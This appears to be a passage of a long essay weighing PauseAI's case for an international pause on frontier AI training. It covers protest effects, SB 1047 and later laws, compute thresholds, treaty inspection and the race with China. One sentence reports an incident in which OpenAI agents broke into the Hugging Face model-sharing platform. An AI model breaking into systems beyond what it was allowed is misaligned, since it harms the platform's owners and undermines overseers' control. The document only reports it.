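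| Moderate | 3.07 | 2.70 |
| Extreme | 2.60 | 2.48 |
| Highly extreme | 2.62 | 2.28 |

Support fell by about 15% once the protesters broke the law, and more extreme action did not lower it further. In experiments with invented Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests, extreme tactics also reduced support.

Petillo replied that support for a movement, support for its cause, and active support, meaning people who come to the next demonstration, are all different. He said the study mostly measured the first, while he cared more about the other two. He granted that the anti-Trump experiment gave some evidence of harm to the cause, but questioned whether a result about such a polarising subject would apply to AI.

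The distinction is fair, because a handful of new recruits may not show up in an average. But Petillo needs passive supporters more than Hallam does. If a blockade gained 100 activists and lost 5,000 sympathisers, Hallam might be pleased, but a politician who needs the district's votes would notice the loss.

Radicals can also damage the moderates' reputation. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes how OpenAI reportedly locked down its offices after threats from someone linked to Stop AI, and how the group denounced him and warned the authorities. After the April 2026 attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) discussed PauseAI US and Stop AI together as groups facing questions. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* calls such attacks morally wrong.

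Some people have doubts about even legal protest. One participant in the criticisms discussion found chants such as "OpenAI sucks" juvenile, and another replied that calling an AI executive reckless was tame by the standards of protest. A third accused PauseAI of copying the climate movement without the scientific consensus behind it. philh (2026), in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, had mixed feelings about attending a protest that February, despite believing that superintelligence may be close. Petillo says he saw almost only goodwill from onlookers at the two protests he joined. These are all impressions, not measurements of how a protest affected public opinion.

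### PauseAI US and the split

PauseAI US has local groups around the country, and Petillo sends Americans to its website to find a meetup. Its founder and executive director, Holly Elmore, took part in a demonstration on Capitol Hill in spring 2026. Elmore had spent a decade as a leader in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she writes that campaigning for a pause forced her to quit her job and eventually leave the movement's community. After moderators reprimanded her on its forum, she mostly stopped posting there because she felt she could not make her case if it upset people.

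Later in 2026, PauseAI publicly withdrew its endorsement of the leadership of PauseAI US. It said campaigners should point out harmful actions but must not attack people's character. It considered such attacks contrary to nonviolence and likely to drive away people the movement needs. It invited American volunteers to keep working with it.

Elmore argues that working for AI companies, or defending them, is wrong and that campaigners have to say so. She thinks polite criticism is too easy to ignore in an emergency and that an angry confrontation may be the first step towards changing someone's mind. Confrontation also brings in donations and recruits.

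Some people in AI safety agreed that PauseAI had reason to separate but thought its rule was a mistake, because deciding whether to trust a company's leader means judging character. They have a point, though an organisation can stick to what a company promised and did and leave judging character to its members.

Petillo's interview and *Explaining the Joke* both predate the split. In the post, he recommended Elmore's essay on public advocacy, which argues that a radical fringe gives moderates more room. If so, a gentle group and a confrontational one could help each other, but only if the public can tell them apart, which their names make difficult.

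### SB 1047

Petillo also supports smaller laws that lead towards a pause, and his main example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow safety plans, and could have faced lawsuits if a model caused deaths or very large losses. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and set up a board to oversee the rules. It passed both houses with three-quarters of the votes cast.

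Haimes had read the bill closely and was unimpressed. He told Petillo it seemed to have no enforcement, although he mentioned the lawsuits himself in an aside recorded later. He also believed no existing model was large enough for the bill to cover.

Petillo agreed that the bill was weak and would not fix the dangers he worries about. But he asked why the companies had fought it so hard if it was ineffective. Haimes suggested that any regulation is a step towards more, and Petillo said this was why he supported it. If companies have to publish their plans, outsiders can say that a plan is terrible, and protected whistleblowers can supply evidence for stronger laws.

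He gives such bills priority over laws like the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which helps people remove intimate images that others posted without consent. He approves of that law, but it deals with a harm that already exists. He argues that if new harms appear faster than legislatures can build coalitions against them, many will go unaddressed.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He wrote that smaller models could be more dangerous than large ones, depending on their use and training data, and that the bill would hinder innovation by applying stringent standards to even basic functions. Petillo said the first reason made no sense, and danger from small models is indeed no excuse for ignoring large ones. His own objection to fixed computing limits also applies to SB 1047, which would have missed a powerful model produced by a smaller training run, but that was a reason to improve the bill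 rather than veto it.

Haimes thought lobbying better explained Newsom's veto of SB 1047. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz spent $140,000 on lobbying in two quarters of 2024 and named only SB 1047 and one other bill. The firm clearly cared about the bill, but its spending doesn't establish why Newsom vetoed it.

Petillo even found some value in the defeat. He argues that a popular demand forces opponents either to concede something that campaigners can build on or to refuse in public and lose sympathy. But by this reasoning, both a law and a veto count as progress, so no outcome could show that the strategy was failing. A fairer test would be whether later laws became stronger.

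### Laws and voters since the veto

The laws passed so far are mostly about disclosure. Newsom signed a lighter bill, SB 53, in 2025. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which was still in committee when Petillo praised it, takes effect in January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Both laws are the kind of stepping stones Petillo asked for, but neither halts a training run.

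The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes much closer to his goal. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and Congress has not passed it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) explains that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development.

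Public opinion has moved well beyond what Petillo found on the street. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% thought development was too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) cites a poll in which 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The agreement between parties is good news for Petillo, who fears polarisation, but people who tell a pollster they are worried may not do something that takes more effort, such as writing a letter.

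There is no good evidence that PauseAI caused these changes. Several other groups were campaigning too, and Fournes himself traces September's surge of interest to Coxon's resignation.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups that favoured AI safety did well. The article considered strong federal legislation much more likely than before, though any bill would still need President Trump's signature.

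## Can a pause be agreed and enforced?

A federal law could stop training runs in the United States, but the pause Petillo wants has to bind every developer in the world. That requires a treaty, which can be enforced only if it restricts something inspectors can find.

### Why he targets frontier training

Petillo told Into AI Safety that PauseAI targets the training of frontier models partly because it expects many of the biggest risks to come from there. He also argued that a treaty on training would need the cooperation of far fewer people than governments would have to police once the technology had spread. Large training runs cost so much that only a few companies attempt them, at a few sites, with hardware from suppliers he describes as monopolies.

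He also argues that the effects of a new model multiply. The model may have abilities its makers did not expect, and he recalls a story about OpenAI staff betting on what a new model would be able to do. Other people then build products on those abilities, and each product changes society. If a model has ten new abilities, each leads to ten products and each product has ten side effects, regulators would face 1,000 side effects that they could have avoided by stopping the training run. Petillo admits that stopping it would also prevent the good effects, but he accepts that loss because he thinks AI is already changing society faster than people can adjust.

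Frontier development is still extremely expensive. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But training a single model takes less computing than outsiders thought. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). SB 1047 used the same threshold, so a treaty that copied it would not have covered most of those models. McCandlish credits better algorithms with many of the recent gains but still considers computing power an important foundation for AI research.

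Petillo acknowledged in 2025 that better algorithms could make any fixed limit out of date. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed for a given performance by a factor of 12, and better model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years. Their largest runs used one ten-millionth of 10^26 operations, so efficiency at the frontier may have improved at a different rate.

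IT之家 reports that since June Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for regulating large developers' models from 10^26 to 10^25 operations used in training. McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 alone had left the rules unable to cover the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. But at the rate Patel and Han measured, efficiency gains would offset a tenfold cut in less than four years.

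Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first phase of training. Each company would stop at an agreed limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The limit would cover gains from more efficient algorithms, because those gains also lower the loss. However, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later phase in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A model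 can also do better by working longer on each question after its release, which uses computing that no limit on training would count.

All this weakens the case for regulating individual training runs more than the case for regulating the few companies that can afford frontier research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, favours capping the total computing power that companies use for AI research and development. Such a cap would still rely on Petillo's bottleneck and would be harder to avoid by moving work between phases of training.

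### The race with China

Petillo thinks the race with China is probably the most significant misconception he encounters. Opponents of a pause argue that if the United States slows down, China will take the lead and a hostile government will control the world's most powerful technology.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A one-year American pause could therefore erase that lead. If AI then sped up its own development, the country in front might gain a permanent lead. Even a government that wanted everyone to stop would have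 reason to continue if it could not tell whether its rival had stopped.

Petillo replies, "that's not how contracts work". He says nobody is seriously asking one country or one company to stop alone. He wants an international treaty that binds everyone, so that no one falls behind by complying. He adds that companies give away their advantages through lax security, which makes no sense even if winning the race is what counts.

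This fully answers the objection to a unilateral pause, but Petillo's claim that nobody seriously proposes one is out of date. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, wants a pause on AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then negotiate with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

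Lifland also uses the race with China as an argument for an agreement. The AI Futures Project thinks making superintelligence safe with high confidence will probably take many years, much longer than the American lead. Staying ahead would not give the US enough time, so even people who distrust China would need an agreement with it. The argument is strong for anyone who shares that estimate, but Amodei evidently doesn't.

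### Cheating and inspection

Governments could sign a treaty and then cheat. Petillo acknowledges that a treaty would need monitoring and enforcement, and that experts would have to "red-team" it by searching for every way a party might break the rules in secret. He does not expect the United States and China to agree quickly, and says the first step is to pick up the phone.

A simple model shows how good the monitoring would have to be. Suppose a government gains G by cheating undetected and loses L if others catch it in time, compared with keeping the treaty. If the chance of detection is p, cheating does not pay when

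p > G / (G + L)

If a government would gain as much from cheating undetected as it would lose from being caught, inspectors have to catch more than half of all cheats to deter it. If the gain is nine times the loss, they have to catch more than 90%. People who see advanced AI as a decisive weapon think the gain is enormous. A government that expected to lose control of the AI would have little to gain by building it in secret, so weaker inspection might be enough. This supports Petillo's insistence that every party must want the agreement, because one that a single country pushes on the others would not last. It also means a treaty is hardest to keep when governments disagree about the danger.

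The chance of detection depends on how much hardware a secret project needs. Nvidia's H100 chip can manage roughly 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice. At that rate, training a model with 10^26 operations in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips, and 10^25 operations would take about 2,900. A site with 29,000 chips would draw tens of megawatts and be hard to hide, but one with 2,900 could pass for an ordinary data centre.

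McCandlish's disclosure therefore worried some people who follow treaty proposals. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project had called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) explains that the group's Plan A would publish algorithmic advances, assuming that monitors would watch every group of chips large enough to exploit them. If small groups of chips are enough, publication also helps developers who violate the treaty. Another commenter concluded that a pause could not last as long as the plan assumed. Vladimir Nesov replied that its length depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities need. Nesov guessed that a strong Claude model that originally took 3 × 10^26 operations to train would still take 10^26 with the latest methods. A treaty has to cover smaller training runs as the required computing falls, and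 banning large runs without restricting research would do little to slow that fall.

Inspection inside a company raises a different difficulty. The independent evaluator METR had deep access to Anthropic when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might have helped other developers. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation. A company would have even more reason to hide such material from a foreign inspector. Counting chips reveals fewer secrets, so a treaty would probably have to rely on that first.

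Companies could make some of the remaining work easier. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check these figures from inside the company. That could give a treaty's inspectors methods to copy, though checking a government that is trying to deceive them would be much harder than checking a company that invites evaluators in.

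### The five-minute pause

Petillo answers critics who doubt that a six-month pause would achieve anything with a thought experiment about a five-minute pause. Nobody could do useful safety research in that time. But if governments monitored and enforced the pause, they must already have talked to one another and set up channels of communication. Experts must have worked out how to detect violations. The parties must have agreed that slowing down was necessary, which Petillo thinks would happen only if their citizens pushed for it and their governments listened.

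A five-minute pause would be valuable as proof that governments had the channels and inspectors needed to stop AI development. They could use the same channels and inspectors for a longer pause.

Consent to a five-minute pause might not carry over so easily to a long one. A government loses almost nothing by pausing for five minutes, and might agree for the publicity while refusing to give up a year of progress. A short pause is also a weak test of inspection, because switching off the known data centres for five minutes proves little about hidden ones, which matter most in a long pause.

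The thought experiment answers the objection that a short pause is pointless, provided that governments can extend it. It doesn't resolve doubts about whether people would use a long pause well. As Kosoy told Petillo, someone still has to do the alignment research. The argument also supports building the channels and the monitoring before anyone agrees to pause. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* makes this more modest case in discussing a 2026 letter from employees of the leading AI companies. It argues that companies and governments may be unable to cooperate when they need to if they don't prepare in advance.

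### Would a pause backfire?

AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would make disaster more likely. Alignment researchers learn by trying a method on a model and correcting what goes wrong, and a pause would restrict them to models no stronger than GPT-4. Belrose pointed to the years before 2020, when researchers had nothing resembling a general AI to study and, in Belrose's view, produced mostly misleading theory.

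The argument that a pause would slow safety research was stronger in 2023 than it is now. A pause today would leave researchers with far stronger models than GPT-4, and Chen and colleagues' agents found plenty of faults to repair even in small models. A pause would still delay finding faults that appear only in models more capable than today's, but building those models is the risk that pause campaigners want to avoid.

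Belrose's second argument is that chips would keep improving during a pause on training, creating what people in the field call a hardware overhang. If their performance for the price doubled every two and a half years, as Belrose assumed, developers would get four times as much computing for their money after five years and 16 times as much after ten. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, AI might improve suddenly, leaving little time to notice and fix problems.

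The jump would be real, but five years of better chips would add about as much as one year of growth in Anthropic's spending on computing without a pause. That spending has been growing about fourfold a year, according to You. New algorithms, and chips that companies bought during the pause, would make the jump larger.

Petillo does not discuss the overhang in the interview. Other supporters of a pause or slowdown have suggested a limit that rises a little every year, which would release the overhang gradually. Belrose doubted that politicians would manage a careful exit from a pause, and expected its end to turn into a fight between parties.

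Belrose also predicted that some countries would stay out, and that the researchers who cared least about safety would move there or companies would secretly rent computers there. Petillo again answers that the treaty must include everyone. But Belrose thought a global pause would carry another danger, because an authority strong enough to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny. Petillo does not reply to this. David Manheim, who has argued for a monitoring agency with the power to hold back frontier models, answered that past arms treaties had not produced tyranny and that bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning had worked. These are fair precedents for inspecting a few hundred large data centres. If training became so cheap that inspectors had to watch small businesses and private homes, Belrose's fear would be harder to dismiss.

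Some critics objected mainly to the timing. The researcher Carl Shulman thought in 2023 that a pause would do more good later and that an early one might use up the political will for it, though Shulman was more open to a binding agreement among the great powers. Elmore, of PauseAI US, replied that campaigners must ask for a pause long before they can get one, and that the idea gains support as it becomes familiar. Waiting is harder to defend now that AI companies use AI for part of their own research, since some of those who wanted to wait had this kind of acceleration in mind.

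### Military AI

Haimes objected that a pause would leave existing military AI running. His examples included Habsora, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which Israeli forces used in the war with Hamas. He also mentioned that the United States had used metadata since the 2000s to decide which people on a kill list to target. Governments could keep improving such tools during a pause.

Petillo cited drones that find and kill people without direct human control, and plans for swarms of them, as more recent developments. Haimes replied that automated targeting had been developing gradually for a long time. In an aside he recorded later, he conceded that militaries were beginning to try out language models and that a pause would probably slow this.

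Haimes is right about the existing weapons, and Petillo never claims that a pause would remove them. Military AI is a bigger problem for the treaty. If armed forces could train frontier models in secret while companies could not, each government would have to worry about the other's military programme, and the race would continue there. A treaty that also covered armed forces would avoid this, but only if they let inspectors into some of their most secret sites.

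### Talks and a delay in 2026

The United States and China have at least agreed to talk about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Amodei welcomed the reporting channel.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). China said in its account that AI should remain under human control. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI,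 but no written statement from the talks included this.

The two governments have some of the communication that a five-minute pause would require, but none of the monitoring. The reported agreement on military decisions concerns how armies use AI, which a halt to frontier training would not settle. None of these accounts mentions a limit on training. Petillo did not expect a quick treaty, so the talks are consistent with his view, but they give little reason to think either government wants to stop.

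Anthropic slowed down unilaterally. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). No incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in such a close race.

Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can keep improving its methods. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. The group's model predicts that keeping this up as AI took over more of the research would delay AI that could fully automate AI research by about two weeks.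 A 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei recommends making law, would delay it by about two months. These forecasts are uncertain. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post also objected that Anthropic had moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety as well.

Petillo never proposed that one company should stop alone, so the delay doesn't test his treaty. The delay lacked the outside enforcement and shared consent that made the five-minute pause valuable. But the forecast counts against his choice to target training, since it suggests that interrupting training does little while research continues. An indefinite ban on larger runs would hold developers back much more than the six-week delay did, but they could use that time to learn how to do more with smaller runs.
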